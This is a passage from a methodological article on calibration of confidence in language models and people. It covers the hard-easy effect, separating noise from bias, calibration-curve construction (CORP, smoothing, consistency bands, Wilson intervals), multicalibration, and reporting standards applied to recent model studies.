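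Juslin and colleagues' conclusion that the hard-easy effect nearly disappears is stronger than these figures support. The 95% confidence interval around the final estimate runs from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 0.7, so the data are still compatible with a sizeable effect. The correction for scale-end effects also depends on the assumption that people's inner judgements are right and all the miscalibration comes from noise. If some of it was real bias, the correction removed part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure. They also warn that errors can accumulate when one correction follows another.

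Their evidence about how researchers choose questions is more convincing. They compared 95 sets of questions that experimenters had selected, or whose origin was unclear, with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Mean confidence was 73% on both, but accuracy was 64% on the selected sets and 72% on the random ones, so people were overconfident by 9 points and 1 point respectively. On hard sets matched for accuracy, people were overconfident by 10 points on the selected sets and 5 on the random ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole difference. Experimenters seem to have favoured questions on which sensible reasoning leads to the wrong answer. Building a test for language models from questions that models get wrong will create overconfidence in the same way.

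Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, takes the criticism further and argues that the presence of the effect can't distinguish good judges from bad ones. He defines it as a negative covariance, across tests, between accuracy a and overconfidence c − a. This covariance is

cov(a, c − a) = cov(a, c) − var(a)

If someone's confidence is unrelated to the questions, the first term on the right is zero and the result is negative whenever the tests differ in accuracy. If someone states the exact chance of success on every question, the effect still appears, because luck raises accuracy on some tests and lowers it on others without affecting confidence. Merkle shows that it also appears for nearly everyone in between. With chances of success spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the variance of the noise would have to be at least 0.167 to remove the effect, but estimates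 for people lie between 0.015 and 0.03.

This is a good reason not to interpret the mere presence of a hard-easy effect, but its size can still be informative. Merkle's derivation assumes that the tests draw their questions from the same pool, so they differ in difficulty only by luck, and luck matters less on a long test. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score will typically differ from 80% by about 8 points on a test of 25 questions but by only about 1 point on a test of 1,000, so luck can hardly explain a 10-point gap on the longer test.

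### How to separate noise from bias

A researcher can avoid linear dependency by determining each task's difficulty without using the answers under study. LifeEval does this with life tables. For other tasks, the researcher can use earlier attempts by the same model. Noise in the model's confidence then averages out within each level of difficulty, except where the limits of the confidence scale cut it off, so a large gap at one level is evidence that the model's confidence doesn't respond enough to difficulty.

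Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, had 410 people solve anagrams at up to three preset levels of difficulty. Participants passed a level if they solved two-thirds of its anagrams. Before starting, they estimated their chance of passing each level. They were underconfident about the easy first level, which 87% of them passed, and overconfident about the harder ones. Because the experiment set the difficulty in advance, its results show that the hard-easy effect in people is not just a product of using the same answers to measure both difficulty and calibration.

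Lévy-Garboua and colleagues attribute the effect to doubt. When people are unsure of an estimate, they give weight to the objection to it, which lowers their confidence in easy tasks and raises it in hard ones. Noise alone, near the ends of the scale, shifts confidence in the same directions, so holding difficulty constant can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A researcher can separate noise from real miscalibration by asking for the model's confidence in the same answer many times. The spread of the figures measures the noise, and their average contains much less of it. Suppose the model that states 100% or 60% varies its figure between repeats of the same task. Its averages are then 88% on every easy task and 72% on every hard one. Answers with the higher average are right 95% of the time, so the model's most confident answers are underconfident by 7 points after averaging, whereas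 before they were overconfident by 14. The false certainty came entirely from noise, but the model's average confidence still differs too little between easy and hard tasks.

If the model instead stated 100% on the same tasks every time, its averages would still be 100% and 60%, and 14% of its certainty claims would still be wrong. Some stable feature of the tasks, perhaps familiar wording, would be making it overconfident. The original table would look the same in both cases, but averaging corrects only the first kind of false certainty.

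Researchers can repeat a request much more easily with a model than with a person, who remembers the previous answer. But a model that always picks its most probable token will return the same figure each time, making the noise look like zero. Researchers need to allow some randomness, and probably to vary the wording of the request too.

The overall signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy is a further check on whether noise explains the error. Noise that is as often upward as downward doesn't change mean confidence in the middle of the scale. Near an end, the scale cuts off part of the noise, which pulls the mean towards the middle but never past it. If accuracy is above the midpoint and mean confidence is higher still, noise in the stated figures can't explain the gap.

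However, noise can create overall overconfidence at an earlier step, when the model chooses its answer. Suppose two options are equally likely, but noise makes one look 60% likely. The model picks that option and states 60% confidence, but is right only half the time. Asking the same question repeatedly would reveal this, because the model would sometimes pick the other option. A researcher can avoid the problem by supplying the answer and asking only how confident the model is in it.

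### What the model studies establish

LifeEval provides the clearest evidence that models respond too little to difficulty. By a rough calculation, noise in the stated figures would need a standard deviation of about 95 points, nearly seven times the estimate for people, to raise the true 9.6% at the narrowest radius to the 34.2% that the models stated. The same noise would have lowered confidence at the widest radius to about 66%, well below the 80.5% they stated. The prompt also gave the models the radius, so they had the information they needed.

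The problem mainly affects older chat models. Michael and colleagues report an average correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of success of 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Squaring these gives 0.88 and 0.23. A reasoning model with a correlation of 0.94 could come close to passing both tests of calibration, but no straight-line rescaling of stated confidence could bring a chat model with a correlation of 0.48 close to passing both.

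The evidence for real underconfidence on easy questions is weaker. Noise of the size that Juslin and colleagues estimated for people would make a model look underconfident by roughly 3 to 6 points at the accuracy levels seen on SciQ and SAT-EN. The average gap on SciQ was 5 points, so noise could explain all of it. The 12-point gap on SAT-EN is at least twice what such noise would produce, and o3's 22-point gap is far larger still. Luck isn't a plausible explanation either, since it would typically move accuracy on the 173 SAT questions by less than 2 points. But the analysis uses only one reply per model and question, so it can't show how noisy the models' stated confidence was.

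On BoolQ, the models were overconfident by 10 points at 82% accuracy. Juslin and colleagues argued that the best evidence of a real bias would be overconfidence on two-option questions with accuracy above 75%, where noise in the stated figures pushes toward underconfidence. They found no human study that showed this to a significant degree with randomly drawn questions. BoolQ's questions aren't a random sample of facts either, and its answer key may have mistakes. But noise in choosing the answer is a poor explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's overconfidence, because its mean confidence of 99.4% leaves almost no room for its figures to vary.

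HaluEval excludes that kind of noise because the researchers supplied the answers. Accuracy was also 52%, close to the middle of the scale, where noise has little effect on mean confidence. The models' 17 points of overconfidence must therefore have another source, perhaps ownership bias.

Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean as an explanation of the hard-easy effect, but they don't think it accounts for all the overconfidence. They suggest that a model may lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing, and that training on human preferences may reward a confident tone.

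The studies of practical tasks also point to a real bias. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 22% of the time, but its mean forecast was 63%. Noise cut off at the bottom of the scale could have raised the mean forecast towards 50% but not past it. Suvarna and colleagues also averaged five forecasts per task, which removes most of the random variation between them. The five separate forecasts would show how large that variation was.

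Sun and colleagues compared people with GPT-4o and found them about equally overconfident when they claimed 100% confidence. A study of certainty claims alone would therefore have found no difference between them. Across all answers, however, people's mean confidence was only 4 points above their accuracy, about what noise would produce, while GPT-4o's was 31 points above. Averaging repeated judgements might remove much of people's false certainty, but it would leave GPT-4o's overall gap almost unchanged.

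## How a calibration curve should be drawn and reported

A calibration curve drawn from the thousand routine tasks in the invented example can show both of the model's errors, only one of them, or neither, depending on how the researcher scores, groups and plots the results.

### Building the curve

The steps are the same for any model:

1. Choose the unit to score, such as an answer, a claim within a long text or an attempt at a task.
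2. Group the units by confidence.
3. Plot each group's accuracy against its mean confidence.
4. Show how many units each group contains.
5. Add an interval to each point.

The choice of unit can greatly change the curve. On multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues had a probability for every option but scored only the one the model favoured. If they had scored all four options, three-quarters of the units would have been wrong options, most of which a good model rejects easily. The curve would mostly show how well the model rejects wrong options, and would be less useful for deciding whether to trust its answers.

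If the model states only a few different confidence levels, each can be its own group. The thousand-task example gives two points, one at 80% confidence and 95% accuracy, the other at 100% confidence and 96% accuracy.

Some researchers plot accuracy against the midpoint of each bin instead of the mean confidence of the answers in it. In the example, this would make the model look underconfident when it claims certainty, although it is actually overconfident. The certain answers are right 96% of the time, and the midpoint of a bin from 90% to 100% is 95%, so they would appear one point above the diagonal.

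The number of answers in each group usually goes in a bar chart below the curve. Without these counts, a reader can't tell whether a point far from the diagonal represents 7 answers or 700.

For the interval, the Wilson formula works well with rates close to 0% or 100%. If p is the observed error rate among n answers and z is 1.96, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

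The model made 12 errors in 300 claims of certainty, which gives an interval for accuracy of 93.1% to 97.7%. For the cautious answers, the interval is 93.1% to 96.4%. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so there is no good evidence that this model is more accurate when it claims to be certain.

### Bins, isotonic curves and smoothed curves

Token probabilities can take thousands of different values, so a researcher has to group them, most simply into equal-width or equal-count bins. Both kinds of bin can produce unstable curves. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three curves looked drastically different. Equal-count bins were also unstable, typically because the same forecast value occurred several times at the edge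 of a bin. The round figures that language models state often repeat in the same way.

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose CORP, a method that chooses the bins automatically. It uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. The procedure starts with a separate group for each confidence value, in increasing order. Whenever a group is less accurate than the one before it, the procedure merges the two and uses their combined accuracy. It repeats this until accuracy never falls from one group to the next.

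Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% confidence, and gets 60, 90, 80 and 95 right. Accuracy falls between the second and third groups, so the program merges them and gives both their combined accuracy of 85%. The finished curve has accuracies of 60%, 85%, 85% and 95%.

Drawing a CORP curve doesn't require choosing a number of bins, so two researchers with the same data will draw the same curve. Flat stretches of the curve also show where differences in confidence carry no detectable information. On many days in the Niamey data, the leading European weather model forecast a chance of rain between about 40% and 81%, and the CORP curve estimates a 48% chance for all of those days.

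The method's weakness is its assumption that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. If the model in the thousand-task example had been right on only 282 of its 300 certain answers (94%) and on 95% of its cautious ones, CORP would merge the two groups and show 94.7% for both. The error rate at 100% confidence would appear as 5.3% instead of 6%, and readers would not see that the certain answers were less accurate. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that violations of the assumption produce flat segments, so the raw accuracies are worth checking wherever the curve is flat.

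A smoothed curve replaces bins with the kind of weighted average that SmoothECE uses. Near 0% and 100%, answers lie on only one side, which would bias an ordinary average. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* explains that Błasiok and Nakkiran's method corrects for this by reflecting the weights at the ends of the scale. Their plots also use the thickness of the line to show the number of answers, according to *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024).

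Smoothing often makes little difference to the overall shape of a calibration curve. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) drew a smoothed curve with a width of 0.1 and found that it mostly agreed with the binned version.

But smoothing is a poor way to examine claims of certainty. In the thousand-task example, with a width of 0.1, about a quarter of the weight at 100% would come from answers given at 80%. This has little effect there because the two groups are almost equally accurate. If the answers given at 80% had been right 80% of the time, the smoothed curve would show the certain answers as 92% accurate instead of 96%, nearly doubling their apparent error rate.

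For stated percentages, the clearest plot usually has one dot for each percentage the model used, with a CORP curve through the dots if there are many. A CORP curve or a smoothed curve also works for token probabilities. In both cases, researchers should report the error rate at exactly 100% on its own, without merging or smoothing it with the rates at other values.

### Consistency bands

A calibrated model's points also miss the diagonal by chance. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced a way to show how large a miss to expect, which works with any choice of bins. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

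1. Assume that every confidence figure is correct.
2. Simulate an outcome for each answer, so that an answer given at 80% comes out right with a probability of 80%.
3. Calculate the accuracy of each group.
4. Repeat this many times and mark the range that contains 95% of the simulated accuracies.

For the 700 answers at 80% confidence, the range is about 77% to 83%. The model's accuracy was 95%, so chance does not plausibly explain its underconfidence. A free function described in R Documentation's *ReliabilityDiagram* returns everything the plot needs for each bin: the mean forecast, the observed frequency, the limits of the range and the number of forecasts.

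These ranges form a consistency band around the diagonal. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows where the true curve could plausibly be. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses consistency bands by default because people usually want to know whether chance could explain the distance from the diagonal. Someone deciding how far to trust a model also needs to know how large the error might be, and a confidence band is better for that. The free software in R-universe's *Reliability Diagrams Using Isotonic Regression* can draw either band.

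At 100% confidence, a consistency band has no width, because every simulated answer is right. Any mistake therefore falls outside it, whether the model makes 1 in 300 answers or 100. This makes the Wilson interval more useful for certainty claims. A researcher who suspects that the model's confidence was rounded up to 100% can also run the simulation with 99.5%, the lowest figure that rounds to 100%. The model would then average 1.5 mistakes in 300 answers, and the chance of 12 or more would be less than one in a million.

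### Why each kind of task needs its own curve

An earlier example had a model that states 80% confidence on every task, whether routine or hard. Its pooled point lies exactly on the diagonal. With 500 tasks of each kind, the full results would be:

| Tasks | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 475 of 500 | 95% | 92.7% to 96.6% | −15 points |
| Hard | 325 of 500 | 65% | 60.7% to 69.1% | +15 points |
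| All | 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77.4% to 82.4% | 0 |

More data wouldn't reveal the problem in a pooled curve. With 100,000 tasks in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to a fraction of a percentage point around 80%, and the model would look even better calibrated.

The pooled point also depends on the proportions of routine and hard tasks. If 90% of the tasks had been routine, accuracy would have been 92%, and the same model would have looked underconfident by 12 points. So a user whose work is mostly routine can't rely on a pooled curve from a test that was half routine and half hard.

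Researchers should draw a separate curve for each kind of task, all on the same axes. Tygert (2021), in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population*, describes the usual version of this plot, which divides the scores into bins and compares average outcomes in one subgroup with those in the whole population. For a curve of routine tasks, researchers should choose the tasks using attempts separate from those plotted.

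### Multicalibration

The formal requirement that calibration hold within groups is called multicalibration, a term that Hébert-Johnson and others introduced in 2018. The researcher specifies a collection of groups, which may overlap, such as routine tasks, arithmetic questions and questions in Spanish. Perfect multicalibration means that, for every group g in the collection and every confidence p the model uses there,

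P(correct | confidence = p, task in g) = p

In practice, the definition allows a small error and makes an exception for very small groups.

Ordinary calibration rules out false claims of certainty, because a calibrated model is never wrong when it reports 100% confidence, but not underconfidence on routine tasks, as the pooled example shows. Multicalibration rules out both if routine tasks are one of the groups. If confidence matches accuracy at every level within those tasks, the average gap between the two on those tasks must be zero.

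Each additional group needs its own data. With ten groups and six confidence levels, there are 60 points to estimate. At an accuracy of 80%, estimating one point to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 answers, so the whole test would take about 15,000 answers unless the groups overlapped. Even if the model were perfectly multicalibrated, about three of the 60 points would fall outside their 95% bands by chance.

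Conformal prediction, a related method, gives a range or set of answers instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the truth at least, say, 90% of the time. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction Assessment* that this guarantee is an average, so the success rate may be much lower for some groups. Earlier work proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee exactly the right rate for every individual case from limited data. Zhou and colleagues instead train a program to predict where the rate falls short, and they report shortfalls separately from excesses. Reporting overconfidence and underconfidence separately would also help with calibration, since the two have different consequences.

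For most studies of language models, a few groups would be enough. The researcher should name them before looking at the results, because searching enough groups will almost always turn up one that looks miscalibrated.

### A separate bin for exactly 100%

The usual definition of the bins, given in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022), extends the last bin by an infinitesimal amount to include 100%. Michael and colleagues instead used a separate bin for exactly 100%.

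Grouping answers given at 100% confidence with less confident ones can hide false certainty. Suppose a model gives 300 answers at 100% confidence and 300 at 92%, and gets 96% of each group right. A bin from 90% to 100% has a mean confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 96%, so its point lies on the diagonal. The underconfidence in the 92% group offsets the overconfidence in the 100% group, so the curve doesn't show that the model was certain of 12 wrong answers.

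A separate bin also shows how many claims the error rate is based on. A model that makes 300 certainty claims without a mistake could still have a true error rate of about 1%. If the true rate is r, the chance of no mistakes in n independent claims is (1 − r)ⁿ. For n = 300, this chance is 5% when r is about 1%, and lower when r is higher. Dividing 3 by the number of claims gives a quick estimate of the error rate at which the chance of no mistakes is 5%.

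By the same calculation, it takes about 3,000 error-free claims to support an accuracy of 99.9%, or about 4,700 claims if one is wrong. The model in the thousand-task example claims certainty on 30% of tasks, so it would have to do 10,000 tasks to make 3,000 such claims. The answer key must also have very few errors, because a key with one wrong answer per thousand would produce about three apparent mistakes in 3,000 claims even if the model made none.

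### Repeated answers to the same question

All these intervals assume that the answers are independent. Repeated answers to the same question are not, because a model that has learned something false will probably make the same mistake every time.

Suppose the 300 certainty claims had come from 100 questions, each asked three times, and the 12 errors from four questions that the model got wrong every time. The sample should then be counted as 100 questions with four failures. The error rate would still be 4%, but the 95% interval would widen from 2.3%–6.9% to 1.6%–9.8%.

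In reality, repeats are often similar without being identical, so the right interval lies somewhere in between. Researchers can find it with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. CAWCR's *Confidence intervals for verification scores*, a guide from an Australian weather and climate research centre, recommends drawing whole blocks of related cases where the individual cases depend on one another. For a test of a language model, each question is a block:

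1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random, putting each one back after drawing it.
2. Include every answer to each question drawn, and include them twice if the question comes up twice.
3. Recalculate the curve, the signed gap and the other scores.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Questions can also depend on one another. If several are about the same passage, or several repairs involve the same piece of software, the passage or the software should be the block. If the original sample contains no mistakes, as can happen with claims of certainty, the bootstrap samples will contain none either, and the interval will have no width. The researcher should then use 3 divided by the number of blocks as the upper limit on the error rate.

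### What to report

A reader needs nine things to interpret a curve:

- The model's version and the date of the test, because companies update models without changing their names.
- The exact prompt, because the text before an answer can change a model's confidence in it from well below its accuracy to well above it.
- The elicitation method, including the number of samples and the amount of randomness, because token probabilities, stated percentages and agreement among samples measure different things.
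- The mix of tasks, because a pooled curve changes with the proportions.
- Accuracy, because it limits how large each error can be.
- The signed gap for each kind of task, because expected calibration error doesn't show its direction and a pooled gap can cancel out.
- A proper score such as the Brier score, because a model can have a perfect curve by always stating its average accuracy.
- The error rate at exactly 100%, with the number of claims, because false certainty barely affects the other scores when it is rare.
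- The treatment of hedged, missing and abstaining replies, because leaving them out can change both confidence and accuracy.

On the last item, it is safest to report the number of such replies and show the results with and without them. If the model in the example had failed to finish another 50 tasks, its accuracy would be 95.3% excluding those tasks and 90.8% counting them as failures.

A complete report for the thousand-task example fits in one table. The whole example is invented, including the details of the model and prompt, and the intervals assume that the tasks are independent.

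| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Model A, version 3.1, tested 1–3 September 2026 |
| Prompt | "Complete the task. Then state the probability, from 0% to 100%, that you succeeded." |
| Elicitation | Stated percentage, one attempt per task |
| Task mix | 1,000 routine tasks, chosen using earlier attempts; no hard tasks |
| Accuracy | 95.3% (93.8% to 96.4%) |
| Signed gap, routine tasks | −9.3 points (−10.7 to −7.9) |
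| Brier score | 0.061 (0.051 to 0.071); always stating 95.3% would score 0.045 |
| Accuracy at 80% confidence | 665 of 700 right, 95.0% (93.1% to 96.4%) |
| Error rate at 100% confidence | 12 of 300 wrong, 4.0% (2.3% to 6.9%) |
| Other replies | No hedged, missing or abstaining replies |

The table shows underconfidence on routine tasks and overconfidence in certainty claims, and neither interval includes zero. It also shows that the results do not cover hard tasks.

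### How recent studies measure up

Michael and colleagues meet most of these requirements. They print their prompts and give accuracy and mean confidence for every model on every set of questions, so a reader can calculate each signed gap. They also explain which replies they left out. But they give no proper score and no intervals, and they show the results at exactly 100% only as points on plots. They name the models, but a name such as GPT-4o has covered several versions.

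There is also a small inconsistency in their bins. The formula assigns a value on the boundary between two bins to the lower bin, while the caption of the calibration plot assigns it to the upper one. This would hardly matter for token probabilities, which rarely fall exactly on a boundary, but models often state figures such as 90% that do.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate standard tasks from hard ones, name all 38 tasks and split the Brier score into its parts. They give bootstrap intervals for how well the ratings predict failure. Because the ratings aren't probabilities, the researchers can't report an error rate at 100% confidence. They refer to one model as "GPT 5.2 mini" but link to the documentation for GPT-5.2, so there is some doubt about which model they tested.

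In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) had models forecast real events listed on Kalshi, a prediction market. The 72,136 yes-or-no questions in the data come from only 1,367 events, so their outcomes are far from independent. For example, the event "Who will win the NBA championship?" has a question for each team, and only one team can win.

Yang and colleagues partly allow for this by averaging the Brier score within each event before averaging across events, and they give 95% intervals for the result. Their main table gives no intervals for expected calibration error, though it ranks Claude Sonnet 4 first (0.041), GPT-5 second (0.042) and Grok-4 third (0.043) on that measure. Differences that small should not determine a ranking without evidence that they exceed chance. The paper handles the task mix well by reporting that 76% of the events were about sports and checking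 whether the results hold with a more balanced mix. Its calibration plots also show the share of forecasts in each bin.

Missing replies are a larger problem in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), which compares methods for estimating confidence. They excluded about 6.5% of outputs overall, mainly because the model had returned nothing or got stuck repeating itself. Of the 51,951 test questions, QwQ-32B kept 50,792 and Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning kept 44,409, so QwQ lost about 2% and Phi about 15%. If Phi failed more often on hard questions, its results come from an easier test. Khanmohammadi and colleagues disclose the exclusions and say they valued valid outputs over equal sample sizes.

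In *Walking Through Uncertainty*, Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) studied models that answer questions about audio recordings. They report accuracy, AUROC and a measure of how accuracy rises as they discard the most uncertain answers. These are reasonable measures for a study of which answers to reject, but neither AUROC nor the last measure can show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

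### The cost of full reporting

Most of the list requires almost no extra work, because the researcher already has the information. The researcher can calculate signed gaps, Brier scores and Wilson intervals from the same answers as the accuracy figure, and describe the prompt and the excluded replies in an appendix.

Collecting more answers often costs little. Michael and colleagues spent about $1,506 to put 7,514 questions to 11 models, or roughly 2 cents per reply. They spent more than 60% of that on running the two Llama models, and they say that recording token probabilities slowed those runs considerably. At that rate, the 10,000 tasks needed for 3,000 certainty claims in the example would cost about $200, plus marking.

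The objection is much stronger for agents. If one attempt at a long task costs $5, the same 10,000 attempts cost $50,000, and an expert may have to check the results. A small sample is then unavoidable, but the researcher can easily report its limits. After 40 certainty claims without a mistake, for example, the true error rate might still be as high as 7%.

Another obstacle is that companies and test designers often keep their questions secret so that models can't train on them. They could still publish a file with one row per answer, giving a question number, the kind of task, the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. Other researchers could then draw a separate curve for each kind of task, choose their own bins and resample by question without seeing the questions.
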